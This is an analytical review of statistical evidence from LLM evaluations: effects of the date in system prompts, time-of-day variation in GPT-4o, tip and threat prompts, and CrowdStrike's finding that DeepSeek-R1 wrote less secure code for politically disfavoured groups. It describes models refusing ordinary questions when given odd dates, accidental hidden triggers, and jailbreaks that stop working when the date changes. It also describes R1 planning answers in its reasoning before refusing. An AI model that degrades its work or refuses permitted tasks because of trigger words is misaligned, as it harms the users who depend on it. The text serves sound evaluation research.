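To find the most disruptive plausible dates, the researchers ranked all 1,096 days from 2024 to 2026 in each cell by how much each date changed the model's output probabilities on 32 prompts. They then measured the model's accuracy on the 96 test questions with each of the top six dates. This avoids data snooping because they chose the dates without using the test questions or accuracy scores. None of the 144 shortlisted comparisons with the baseline reached p below 0.05, even without correction for multiple comparisons. The closest was the February 2 result, with a p-value of 0.050.

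The eight random dates gave 192 further comparisons. Two had a p-value below 0.05, and one of those was an improvement. If 5% of harmless comparisons came out significant, we would expect 9.6 significant results.

The shortfall comes mainly from the exact McNemar test, which ignores every question with the same result under both dates. The test counts the flips in each direction and calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. When only a few questions flip, the possible p-values are far apart, and the largest one below 0.05 may be well below it.

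| Questions that flip | Least uneven split with p below 0.05 | Probability of a significant result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0% |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.1% |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 3.9% |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 3.5% |

A churn of 6.6% means about six flips among 96 questions, and five or fewer flips cannot produce a significant result. A rough calculation from each model's average churn gives about three expected significant results in 192 tests, so finding two is unremarkable.

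Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the same conservatism across 9,595 scenarios, where the exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. This version would give five flips in the same direction a p-value of 0.031 instead of 0.063, and its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios.

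The eight comparisons in each cell are also not independent, because they all use the same baseline. If the baseline date scored high by chance, all eight other dates would look worse. Sharing a baseline doesn't change the expected number of significant results, but it makes the actual number more variable.

The low count is consistent with no effect, but it is weak evidence against a small one. To be significant in this test, a net loss must be at least six of the 96 questions, or 6.25 points, and a net loss of exactly six is significant only if no question changes from wrong to right. The multiple-choice gaps in *Dating the Model* average 2.5 points, and the November experiment would have missed effects of that size.

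Averages over several dates are more informative. Across 21 of the 24 cells, accuracy averaged 0.7 points above the baseline under the shortlisted dates and 0.5 points above it under the random ones. In the other three cells (Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU and IFEval, and gpt-oss-20B on IFEval), accuracy under the shortlisted dates averaged between 2.8 and 5.6 points below the baseline. These three would be worth retesting with more questions, but the researchers singled them out after seeing the results.

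### Outputs that change when scores do not

A model's output can change a great deal while its score stays the same. In the November experiment, final answers under two plausible dates differed by at least one character in 38 to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Correctness differed in only 2.7 to 15.9% of cases, and those differences mostly canceled out in the total score.

The researchers also measured the change in output probabilities directly, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the two Llama models, the month explained 41 to 63% of the variance in the logarithm of this divergence across the 1,096 dates. January dates shifted the output of Llama-3.2-3B five times as much as the median date did. For Mistral's model, the year explained 83 to 95% of the variance, and the month mattered little.

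These percentages describe how far the output moved from the baseline, which does not directly indicate accuracy. They also depend on the choice of baseline. The Llama baseline was July 14, 2026, and January is the month furthest from July. January also comes just after December 2023, when the training data ends according to the Llama system prompt. The researchers say they would need a second baseline to separate these explanations.

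For the Llama models, the length of answers also differed by 11 to 12% on average between two dates. This average counts increases and decreases alike, so it can't show whether answers were shorter in December.

Changing the date can stop a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) from working. The researchers tested 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B under one date. Under each of nine other plausible dates, 68% to 85% still worked. More than half failed under at least one of the eight randomly chosen dates, but only 2.5% failed under all eight.

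Part of this decline is a selection effect like the one for published stock signals, because the list contained only prompts that had worked under the original date. The researchers also tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which they had not selected based on earlier results, and no plausible date significantly changed any model's refusal rate. An evaluator who tests known jailbreaks under a new date could easily mistake this effect for an improvement in safety.

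### Dates that do lower scores

The November researchers also searched for harmful dates in any year from 0 to 9999, about 3.7 million candidates. They used the model's gradients (how the output responds to small changes in the input) to find dates that would shift its output most. They searched with 32 prompts, chose among the resulting dates with another 32, and used the 96 test questions only at the end.

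Five of the resulting 48 comparisons survived a Bonferroni correction for all 48. All five involved Llama models.

| Model | Benchmark | Date | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | February 25, 1941 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | September 28, 1963 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | July 1, 1963 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | May 1, 1342 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | January 17, 3846 | 36.5 |

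For the last of these, 36 answers changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, giving a p-value of about 5.5 in 10 billion. This would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 3.7 million candidates. The others would not pass, but they don't have to, because they were tested on new questions.

These dates are accidental triggers. When one of them appeared in the system prompt, the models often refused to answer or objected that the date made no sense. Refusals accounted for 61% of the newly wrong answers that the researchers checked for Llama-3.2-3B. The system prompt's statement that the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 contributed to this. When the researchers changed that cutoff to 1900, so that 1941 and 1963 came after it, the drop in score disappeared on MMLU and shrank to 5.2 points on IFEval.

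The exact date can matter as much as the year. Dates in 1342 and 3846 that were found by search lowered Llama-3.1-8B's benchmark accuracy by 28 and 36 points, respectively, but July 14 of those years did not lower it on the same benchmarks. An evaluator who tested only one day from each year could have missed both triggers. The random dates the researchers tried outside 2024–2026 did not reveal them either, so a null result from a few random contexts is weak evidence that a model has no rare triggers.

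### Where the papers disagree and what they recommend

The two papers appear to conflict mostly because they report different statistics. The first reports gaps between the best and worst dates, and the second reports few significant differences, but these results are compatible. Both papers found that the date changes individual answers, and neither found a plausible date that is consistently better or worse across models.

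The papers do disagree about how the date compares with batch size, the number of prompts a computer processes together. *Dating the Model* concludes that the date matters more, because accuracy varied by 0.78% of its mean across dates and 0.61% across batch sizes. But this comparison covers one model on one benchmark and used only eight batch sizes, so the second figure has a standard error of about 0.16 and the difference could easily be chance. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, changing the date by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of answers, and changing the batch size flipped 4.2%. This comparison covers all 24 cells and is more convincing.

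*Dating the Model* recommends removing the date from the template where possible, and otherwise using one fixed date and reporting it. Without a date, every model's multiple-choice accuracy fell within the range measured with dates across the year. *The Date You Didn't Set* recommends keeping the date fixed, logging it with every result, and reporting it alongside the random seed and decoding settings. It also suggests that developers search for harmful dates before releasing a model.

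Logging the prompt is useful even when an evaluator thinks she knows what date it contains. In the detailed logs of a public leaderboard, the November researchers found that Llama-3.2-3B had run on September 27, 2024 with a prompt that gave the date as July 26, because the template had used its default date.

Fixing the date makes a result repeatable, but the score still depends on one arbitrary date. An evaluator who wants a more general estimate can spread runs over several dates, although it is usually better to add new questions first. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

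Evaluators of commercial models may be unable to remove the date or hold it constant. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the date they set for an evaluation conflicted with the one OpenAI had added. The conflict confused some models but not others, so the test partly measured how models resolved it. The developer asked OpenAI for a way to turn off or override the added date.

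## Whether GPT-4o performs differently by hour and weekday

An evaluator who sends exactly the same prompt at different times may get different results, because she doesn't control the servers that run a commercial model. Some users suspect that models get worse at busy hours. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested this by asking a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question around the clock for three months. They concluded that daily and weekly cycles account for about 20% of the variance in its average score.

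This experiment used the same prompt throughout, unlike the experiments that state a date, so a real effect would come from the service and not from a trigger in the input. The one exception would be a date that the provider adds to the input, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.1. A hidden date could cause differences between days of the week, but not between hours of the same day.

### Ten answers every three hours

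The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and listed four statements about batteries and bulbs, only one of them true. The model got 0.25 points for each statement it correctly selected or left out, so picking the true statement and one false one scored 0.75.

Tschisgale and Wulff sent the question to the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 ten times every three hours, at temperature 1, from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The 6,930 answers had an average score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260. The researchers averaged the ten scores at each time point. A technical failure left nine time points without data, and they filled these in with the overall average to get a series of 702 points.

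GPT-4o's performance showed no detectable drift over the three months. The slope of a straight line fitted to the series did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.303), with standard errors that allow for correlation between measurements up to a week apart. If those standard errors were close to what sampling noise implies, the test had 80% power to detect a total change of about 0.03 points. A large gradual decline is therefore unlikely.

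The best-known evidence of drift in GPT-4 comes from comparing two versions of the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% in the March 2023 version to 51.1% in the June version on 1,000 questions. The June version called almost every number composite, so it was right about half the time because half of the numbers were composite. The average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version had stopped working through the steps. The drop in accuracy is too large to be a product of multiple testing, but it is a difference between versions, whereas Tschisgale and Wulff asked whether a single version stays the same.

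### Eighty-seven frequencies

To look for cycles they used Fourier analysis, which describes a series as a sum of waves and measures the power of each, meaning how strongly the series varies at that frequency. They proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the series into overlapping segments of 175 time points, or about 22 days.
2. Calculate the power at each frequency in each segment, and average over the segments (Welch's method).
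3. Shuffle the 702 averages into random order 1,000 times, and repeat steps 1 and 2 on every shuffled series.
4. Call a frequency significant if its real power exceeds 95% of the shuffled values at that frequency.

Six frequencies passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. There was no significant peak at 24 hours.

Segments of 175 points give 87 frequencies, and step 4 tests each of them at the 5% level. A series with no cycles would therefore produce about 4.4 significant frequencies on average, and, if the frequencies were independent, six or more about 27% of the time. Tschisgale and Wulff did not correct for multiple testing.

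They could have done so with the same shuffles. The test would find the strongest peak in each shuffled series, at whatever frequency it occurs, and compare the strongest real peak with those. The Reality Check tests the best trading rule in the same way. The strongest real peak, at 21.0 hours, has about 2.3 times the power expected from noise. Its p-value would be roughly 0.007 if that frequency had been chosen in advance, but a search through 87 frequencies of pure noise would find a peak at least that strong nearly half the time.

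### Where the 20% comes from

Tschisgale and Wulff report that six significant frequencies account for 20.3% of the variance, but the same search would find nearly as much in pure noise. They added up the power at the six frequencies and divided by the variance of the series. By this measure, an average frequency in a noise series accounts for about 1.7% of the variance. (The shares of all 87 frequencies add up to about 150%, because the method spreads each wave over neighboring frequencies.) A frequency that passes the threshold accounts for about 3.5%, since only the strong ones pass. The search would therefore attribute about 15% of the variance to cycles in an average noise series, and about 21% in one with six significant frequencies.

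The total variance also suggests that any cycles are small. If GPT-4o's performance never changed, averages of ten answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068. The actual series has a variance of about 0.0069, calculated from the published powers and the 20.3%. If real cycles had made up a fifth of the variance, the total should have been about 0.0083, roughly three standard errors higher. The best estimate is that real changes of every kind account for only 1 to 3% of the variance, though the uncertainty allows for up to about 14%.

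Tschisgale and Wulff also report that the cycles move the score by 0.139 points from peak to trough, or about 14% of the scale. This is the distance between the highest and lowest points of the sum of six waves, which they had selected for being strong. That selection inflates the figure, just as selection inflates the returns of published stock signals.

### A null for a series with memory

Shuffling also tests the wrong null hypothesis if measurements taken close together in time resemble each other. Suppose one server change lowers scores for three days and another raises them for a week. The scores then drift slowly without repeating, which adds power at low frequencies. Shuffling destroys this drift along with any cycles, so the real series can have more power than the shuffled ones at periods of several days even though it has no weekly cycle.

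A better null keeps the autocorrelation (the similarity between successive values) and removes only the cycles. A simple version is

x(t) = φ × x(t − 1) + e(t)

where x(t) is the score's distance from its average at time t, φ is the correlation between successive values, and e(t) is fresh noise. The analyst estimates φ from the real series, simulates 1,000 artificial ones, and uses them in place of the shuffles. The difference can be large. With φ = 0.2 and no cycle at all, the shuffling test would declare the 7.3-day frequency significant nearly 30% of the time instead of 5%.

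Tschisgale and Wulff allowed for autocorrelation when they tested for drift but not when they tested for cycles. That omission probably matters less here than the 87 comparisons, because a series that is almost entirely sampling noise can't have much autocorrelation.

### The periods they expected

Tschisgale and Wulff had a specific expectation, which counts in their favor: a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. Multiplying a 24-hour cycle by a 7-day cycle produces waves at the sum and difference of the two frequencies, with periods of 21 and 28 hours. If the family of comparisons contained only these two periods, 24 hours and 7 days, the peaks at 21.0 hours and 7.3 days would probably both pass Holm's rule, but narrowly. This is some evidence for a small cycle.

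The other peaks fit less well. They attribute the 30.9-hour peak to the expected 28-hour wave, blurred by limited resolution. But their frequencies included periods of 27.6 and 29.2 hours, where a 28-hour wave should have been stronger. They explain the 9.6-hour peak as a by-product of a 12-hour wave and expect such by-products near 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but their formula gives 12.9 and 11.2. They also take the missing 24-hour peak as a sign that the daily rhythm varies over the week. An explanation that fits whether or not a peak appears is hard to refute, and they report no preregistered list of periods.

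A single analysis of variance could replace the whole search, because any pattern that repeats every week, whatever its shape, must appear in the average scores for the 56 combinations of weekday and time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff plotted these averages as a heat map but did not test them. The analysis would compare the differences among the averages with the noise within each combination. Its F-statistic would be about 1 if there were no weekly pattern and about 4 if the pattern explained a fifth of the variance. Anything above roughly 1.4 would be significant.

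They could also have used the first half of the series to predict the second. If the 20% figure were right, the 56 averages from the first six weeks should correlate with the later scores at about 0.35, more than six standard errors from zero. The data are public, so anyone can run both checks.

### Load, hardware or chance

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as the cause, though they say their data can't establish this. At busy times a provider might shorten prompts or send requests to a compressed version of the model, which would be faster but less accurate. Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the company never silently changes its API models, apart from one whose name marks it as the latest version. This statement is evidence about OpenAI's policy but doesn't rule out faults.

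Load can also change outputs unintentionally, through rounding. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran an open model on their own server with software designed to prevent this, and found that concurrent traffic still raised disagreement between identical requests 8.4-fold. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a setup where such software worked. All 350 outputs under concurrent traffic were identical to those from requests sent one at a time, whereas without the software, outputs varied on 58 of 70 prompts. But rounding is unlikely to cause a large cycle in GPT-4o's average score, because at temperature 1 a change in the last digits barely alters the probability of each answer.

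Different machines could matter more, especially if a provider brings older ones into use at peak times. The possible explanations lead to different predictions:

| Observation | Provider lowers quality under load | Machines or batches differ | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task at the same times | Scores fall at the same hours | Scores may move either way | No shared pattern |
| Response times | Scores fall when responses are slow | Scores depend on the machine | No relation |
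| Second provider | Cycle follows its own traffic | Different pattern or none | No stable pattern |
| Private server with steady traffic | No cycle | No cycle | The same search finds about as many peaks |
| New weeks | Same hours are bad again | Pattern repeats only if routing does | Pattern disappears |

Several groups have made parts of these comparisons, and none found a daily or weekly cycle. In five sessions a day, Zhu and Zhang sent a commercial model the same 100 requests, each asking it to rank ten candidate solutions. Two sessions on the same day gave identical rankings for a median of 80.5% of requests, compared with 80.0% for two sessions on different days. A preregistered repeat over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%, and four providers, including OpenAI with GPT-4.1, also showed no difference between same-day and different-day sessions. These figures measure consistency, so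 a fall in accuracy that left consistency unchanged would not appear in them.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes running GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because of lighter load, but average performance stayed fairly stable. Five days are too few to rule out a small effect.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant data. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They tracked the same GPT-4o snapshot from June to December 2025, a period that includes all of Tschisgale and Wulff's. They detected no change in any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including this one, compared with 37 suspected changes across all providers. Their test compares one day's readings with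 the next day's, so a 24-hour cycle would average out, and it flags only large jumps. But the hourly readings could still settle much of the question, because they contain no noise from random sampling and should clearly show a switch to a compressed model every afternoon.

### Faults that users noticed first

Services do change under a fixed model name, and users have sometimes noticed. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. *Model output quality* (2025), an Anthropic incident log, confirms that one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic said that user reports helped it find the bugs and that it never lowers quality because of demand. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that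 the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the problem to three product changes, and that the API and the model's weights were unaffected. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that one of these changes, made on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort, trading quality for speed because some users faced extreme delays. Anthropic reversed it on April 7.

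A week-long investigation into complaints about OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, found no single large cause. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which the company removed, and a bug that made the model switch languages in less than 0.25% of sessions. Engineers had included time of day in their statistical models of user retention, but they don't report it as a problem.

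Most of these faults began on one date and ended with a fix, so they would appear in a time series as steps, not cycles. The closest case to a load effect is Zhipu's GLM-5, which produced garbled text during heavy coding traffic, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. Companies tend to publish an investigation when they find something, so the confirmed cases don't show how often complaints are right.

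A change in a model's behavior between two test sessions can look like the effect of a trigger. Such a change could also explain Lynch's result. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* found that labels differed no more between two days than within a day for 13 of 14 deployments. The exception, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but on one or two prompts the label changed from the first day to the second, even though the model name stayed the same. An evaluator can guard against such shifts by testing the two contexts in random order within the same session, so that any change in the service affects both alike.

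## Payments, threats and political words in prompts

Many users believe that a bribe or a threat improves a model's performance. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested such prompts at the Wharton School in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. They found little effect on average but large differences on individual questions. A few months later, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, described an apparent accidental trigger. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. In both cases, the most striking figures are the extremes of a large set of comparisons.

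### Tips and threats

Meincke and colleagues added eight messages to test questions. One offered a tip of a thousand dollars and another a tip of a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or complain to HR, and one looked like an email warning that the model would be shut down if it made a single mistake. The test used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Five models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) answered every question 25 times with each message and 25 times without any. Each model therefore gave 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

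Eight messages, five models and two benchmarks give 80 comparisons with the baseline, so about four should be significant by chance. Meincke and colleagues found 15, of which 14 involved the two Gemini models. Some messages therefore had real effects, though rarely useful ones. The email lowered the Gemini models' scores because they responded to it instead of answering the question.

One message raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 10 points, too much to be run-to-run noise. It told the model to play an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, mentioned a predecessor killed for careless work, and promised $1 billion. The experiment can't show which of these details mattered. Among the messages, only the distracting email had a strong effect on GPQA.

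Most of the other effects were small. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that a question was important for the user's career lowered its GPQA score by 4.0 points (p = 0.002), a result that would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the 40 comparisons on that benchmark. The 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 6.5 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a true effect of a point or two.

Newer models gave a similar result. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times per prompt. Neither an offer of pay for correct answers nor a request to behave like a human participant changed performance significantly. The software generated the problem for each attempt, so the result doesn't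 depend on one fixed list of questions, but it covers only eight kinds of task.

### Swings on single questions

Meincke and colleagues report that the messages raised accuracy on individual GPQA questions by up to 36 percentage points and lowered it by up to 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest drop was 35. They conclude that nobody can reliably predict whether a message will help or hurt on a particular question.

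Chance easily produces swings of this size. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 answers has a standard error of 14 points, so a swing of 28 points is just significant. If a message had no effect on any question, about 10 of the 198 GPQA questions would still pass a 0.05 test, roughly five in each direction. Any total from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. Across all 40 combinations of message and model, there would be about 400 false findings.

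Luck could also explain the largest gains. If the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, luck alone would produce an average of 0.7 gains of 36 points or more for each combination of message and model, or about 27 across all 40 combinations. The real number should be lower, because models get many questions right or wrong almost every time. But even if only a fifth of the questions had success rates spread this way, luck would produce about five such gains. It would also explain why nobody could predict which questions would benefit.

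The message may still affect individual questions, because gains on some can cancel losses on others and leave the average unchanged. The spread of all 198 differences tests this better than the extremes do. Sampling noise alone would give the differences a standard deviation of about 12 points if success rates were evenly spread, and never more than about 14. A clearly larger standard deviation would mean that the message does affect individual questions.

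To find out which questions it affects, an evaluator has to rerun the ones she selected. Suppose ten questions passed the first test:

1. She collects fresh answers with the message and without it. Reusing the old baseline would preserve any bad luck in it.
2. She counts how many questions are significant again in the same direction. Each harmless question has a 2.5% chance, so two or more out of ten would happen by luck only about 2.5% of the time. That would be good evidence that some of the effects are real.
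3. To name a particular question, she needs a p-value below 0.005, which is Bonferroni's limit for ten tests.

The rerun should be larger than the original test, because selection has probably inflated the first estimates. If the true effect behind a 36-point swing is 18 points, she needs about 200 answers per prompt for 80% power at the stricter threshold. Ten questions would take 4,000 answers, fewer than the Wharton team collected for one message and one model on GPQA.

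### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as an assistant that generates code, and most versions of the prompt added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions, including the plain one. R1 attempted each task five times with each version, giving 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total.

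Without any added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a human scored 85 of the answers. The judge's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91%, with an F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of vulnerable answers that the judge flagged with the share of flagged answers that were vulnerable.) These figures imply that between 36% and 49% of the 85 answers were vulnerable, about twice R1's rate. The sample may have included other models' answers, so the judge's accuracy on R1 alone is uncertain. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge's input included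 the political phrases. If it did, and the judge scored code for Tibet more harshly, the result would look the same as if that code were less secure.

CrowdStrike compared R1 with two unnamed open Western models, one with 70 billion parameters and a reasoning model with 120 billion. It also tested a smaller model trained on R1's answers, which it says often had even more extreme biases. Run-to-run noise in two models is independent, so if the same words raised the rate in both R1 and the smaller model, chance would be unlikely to explain it. CrowdStrike gives no figures for this comparison.

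The evidence on refusals is much clearer. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. No plausible number of comparisons could produce a gap that large by chance. R1 would often write a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the model without any external filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

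### The largest gap that chance would produce

CrowdStrike says several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it published no p-values or counts for each configuration and doesn't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. With 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The percentages allow a rough check. A rate of 27.2% is exactly 68 of 250 answers, and 19% must be 47 or 48. Suppose the true rate was 19% in every configuration:

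1. The standard error of one measured rate is √(0.19 × 0.81 / 250), or 2.5 points.
2. The highest of 120 such rates lies about 2.6 standard errors above the true rate on average, which is 6.4 points. The expected highest rate is therefore about 25.4%.
3. The baseline is also a noisy measurement. Allowing for that, the highest rate would be at least 8.2 points above the measured baseline about a quarter of the time.

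This calculation treats the 250 answers as independent, which probably overstates the noise. R1 attempted the same 50 tasks in every configuration, so differences in task difficulty cancel out in the comparison. The second column of figures assumes that those differences account for half the variance.

| | Independent answers | Tasks account for half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one rate (points) | 2.5 | 1.8 |
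| Expected highest of 120 rates | 25.4% | 23.5% |
| Chance of a gap of 8.2 points or more | about 25% | about 3% |
| p-value if this were the only comparison | 0.03 | 0.002 |

The evidence for the Tibet result could therefore be weak or fairly strong, and only the counts for each task could show which. Even if it is fairly strong, the single-test p-value would be above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0004.

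The baseline is also the wrong comparison for judging the effect of the word "Tibet", because the prompt mentioned an industrial control system too. The *Washington Post* described the experiment in September 2025, two months before CrowdStrike's own report. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, requests for industrial control systems produced flawed code 22.8% of the time, which is exactly 57 of 250. If that is the rate without a political phrase, the word "Tibet" did not cause nearly half of the gap. The remaining difference of 4.4 points has a p-value of 0.26, or 0.11 under the more favorable assumption.

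The largest reported rate was 42.1%, for industrial control systems run by the Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of requests that mentioned this group, and no whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1%, so the figure probably covers only the hundred or so requests R1 accepted. The difference from 22.8% would then have a p-value of about 0.0004, right at the Bonferroni limit. But the tasks R1 accepted may have been riskier than those it refused, and hostility to the Islamic State is hardly specific to China.

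CrowdStrike probably has the data for a much better test. Its list contains 13 named organizations, 11 general settings and 8 political or geographical phrases. The total of 121 fits if the named organizations appeared only on their own, and the 11 general settings, plus the option of no setting, each appeared with every phrase and with no phrase (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). Each phrase would then have 3,000 answers across 12 settings, to compare with 3,000 answers from the same settings without a phrase. The standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, so an effect of 4 points would usually pass a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. CrowdStrike says that Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code. This finding may come from such an analysis, but CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it tested it.

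### Predicted effects and later explanations

A prior reason to expect an effect makes a significant result more convincing. For a test with power 0.8 at the 0.05 threshold,

odds after a significant result = odds before × 0.8 / 0.05

so the result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16. In the example of a search through 200 contexts, where one in twenty had a real effect, the probability was still only 46%. If earlier evidence had already made the effect as likely as not, the probability rises to 94%.

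There was good reason to expect R1 to treat some political subjects differently. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used in developing R1, censored the same prompts in a similar way but much less often. These findings and rules give strong reason to expect refusals, but much weaker reason to expect insecure code. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the *Post* that people had worried about such an effect "largely without evidence".

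It also matters whether CrowdStrike predicted the effect or noticed it. Its report calls political biases "easy to anticipate and thus prove", but its podcast describes a project that began with a general question about R1's security risks and ended with researchers discovering trigger words. The researchers must have had politics in mind when they put Tibet and Falun Gong on the list. But the list also included a retail company, a healthcare provider and an environmental group, and CrowdStrike mentions no dated record of which phrases it expected to matter.

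An explanation offered after a result doesn't raise the prior odds in the same way, because people can usually find one for any result. If R1 had written safer code for Tibet, someone could have suggested that it takes extra care with sensitive subjects. According to the Slashdot excerpt, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts offered three explanations for the unsafe code: deliberate sabotage, poor training data from places like Tibet, and the model inferring for itself that rebels should get bad code.

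CrowdStrike's report favors a fourth explanation, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task has broad side effects. In this explanation, political training taught R1 to associate certain groups with negative traits, which then affected its code. However, the original research, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*, found that training on insecure code made models misbehave in general. CrowdStrike's explanation requires the reverse effect, with political training leading to insecure code.

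These explanations become useful once they predict something new. If the cause is poor training data, R1 should also write worse code for other places with few software projects, such as Bhutan, and Western models might do the same. If the cause is a negative association, mentioning other widely disliked groups should have a similar effect, as the Islamic State result suggests. A Slashdot commenter proposed that any odd detail might distract the model, such as a claim to be on the Monty Python film crew. CrowdStrike's eight phrases can't distinguish between these explanations because only one of the phrases, "based in the USA", is uncontroversial.

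### Caveats, replies and replications

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It also says that the words raise the rate of vulnerable code over many runs but don't produce it every time, and that other models may have their own triggers.

CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products, and its *Securing AI-Generated Code with Multiple Self-Learning AI Agents* describes a prototype that finds vulnerabilities in AI-written code. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it is another reason to want the counts. DeepSeek had not responded to the *Post*'s request for comment when Tom's Hardware covered the story.

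In a follow-up experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur group and found severe flaws every time. A football fan club's website also had some flaws, but they were far less serious. VentureBeat went further than the report and wrote that the flaws "disappeared" in a neutral context.

The only direct replication attempt found no noticeable effect, but it had little statistical power. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz about work in a research training program, reports two tests. The first ran two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. The second used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model. Neither showed a noticeable difference. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, the first test, with 100 answers per context,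 would detect the difference only about 28% of the time. The second would detect the same difference about 64% of the time if it had 282 answers per context.

The replicators' measurements differ so much from CrowdStrike's that the two are hard to compare. On the replicators' own tasks, the judge rated 85% of R1's answers as vulnerable even without a trigger. A commenter who read the answers agreed that the code was insecure, so the tasks were probably harder than CrowdStrike's or the standard stricter. With a rate already that high, a trigger had little room to raise it. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no security background.

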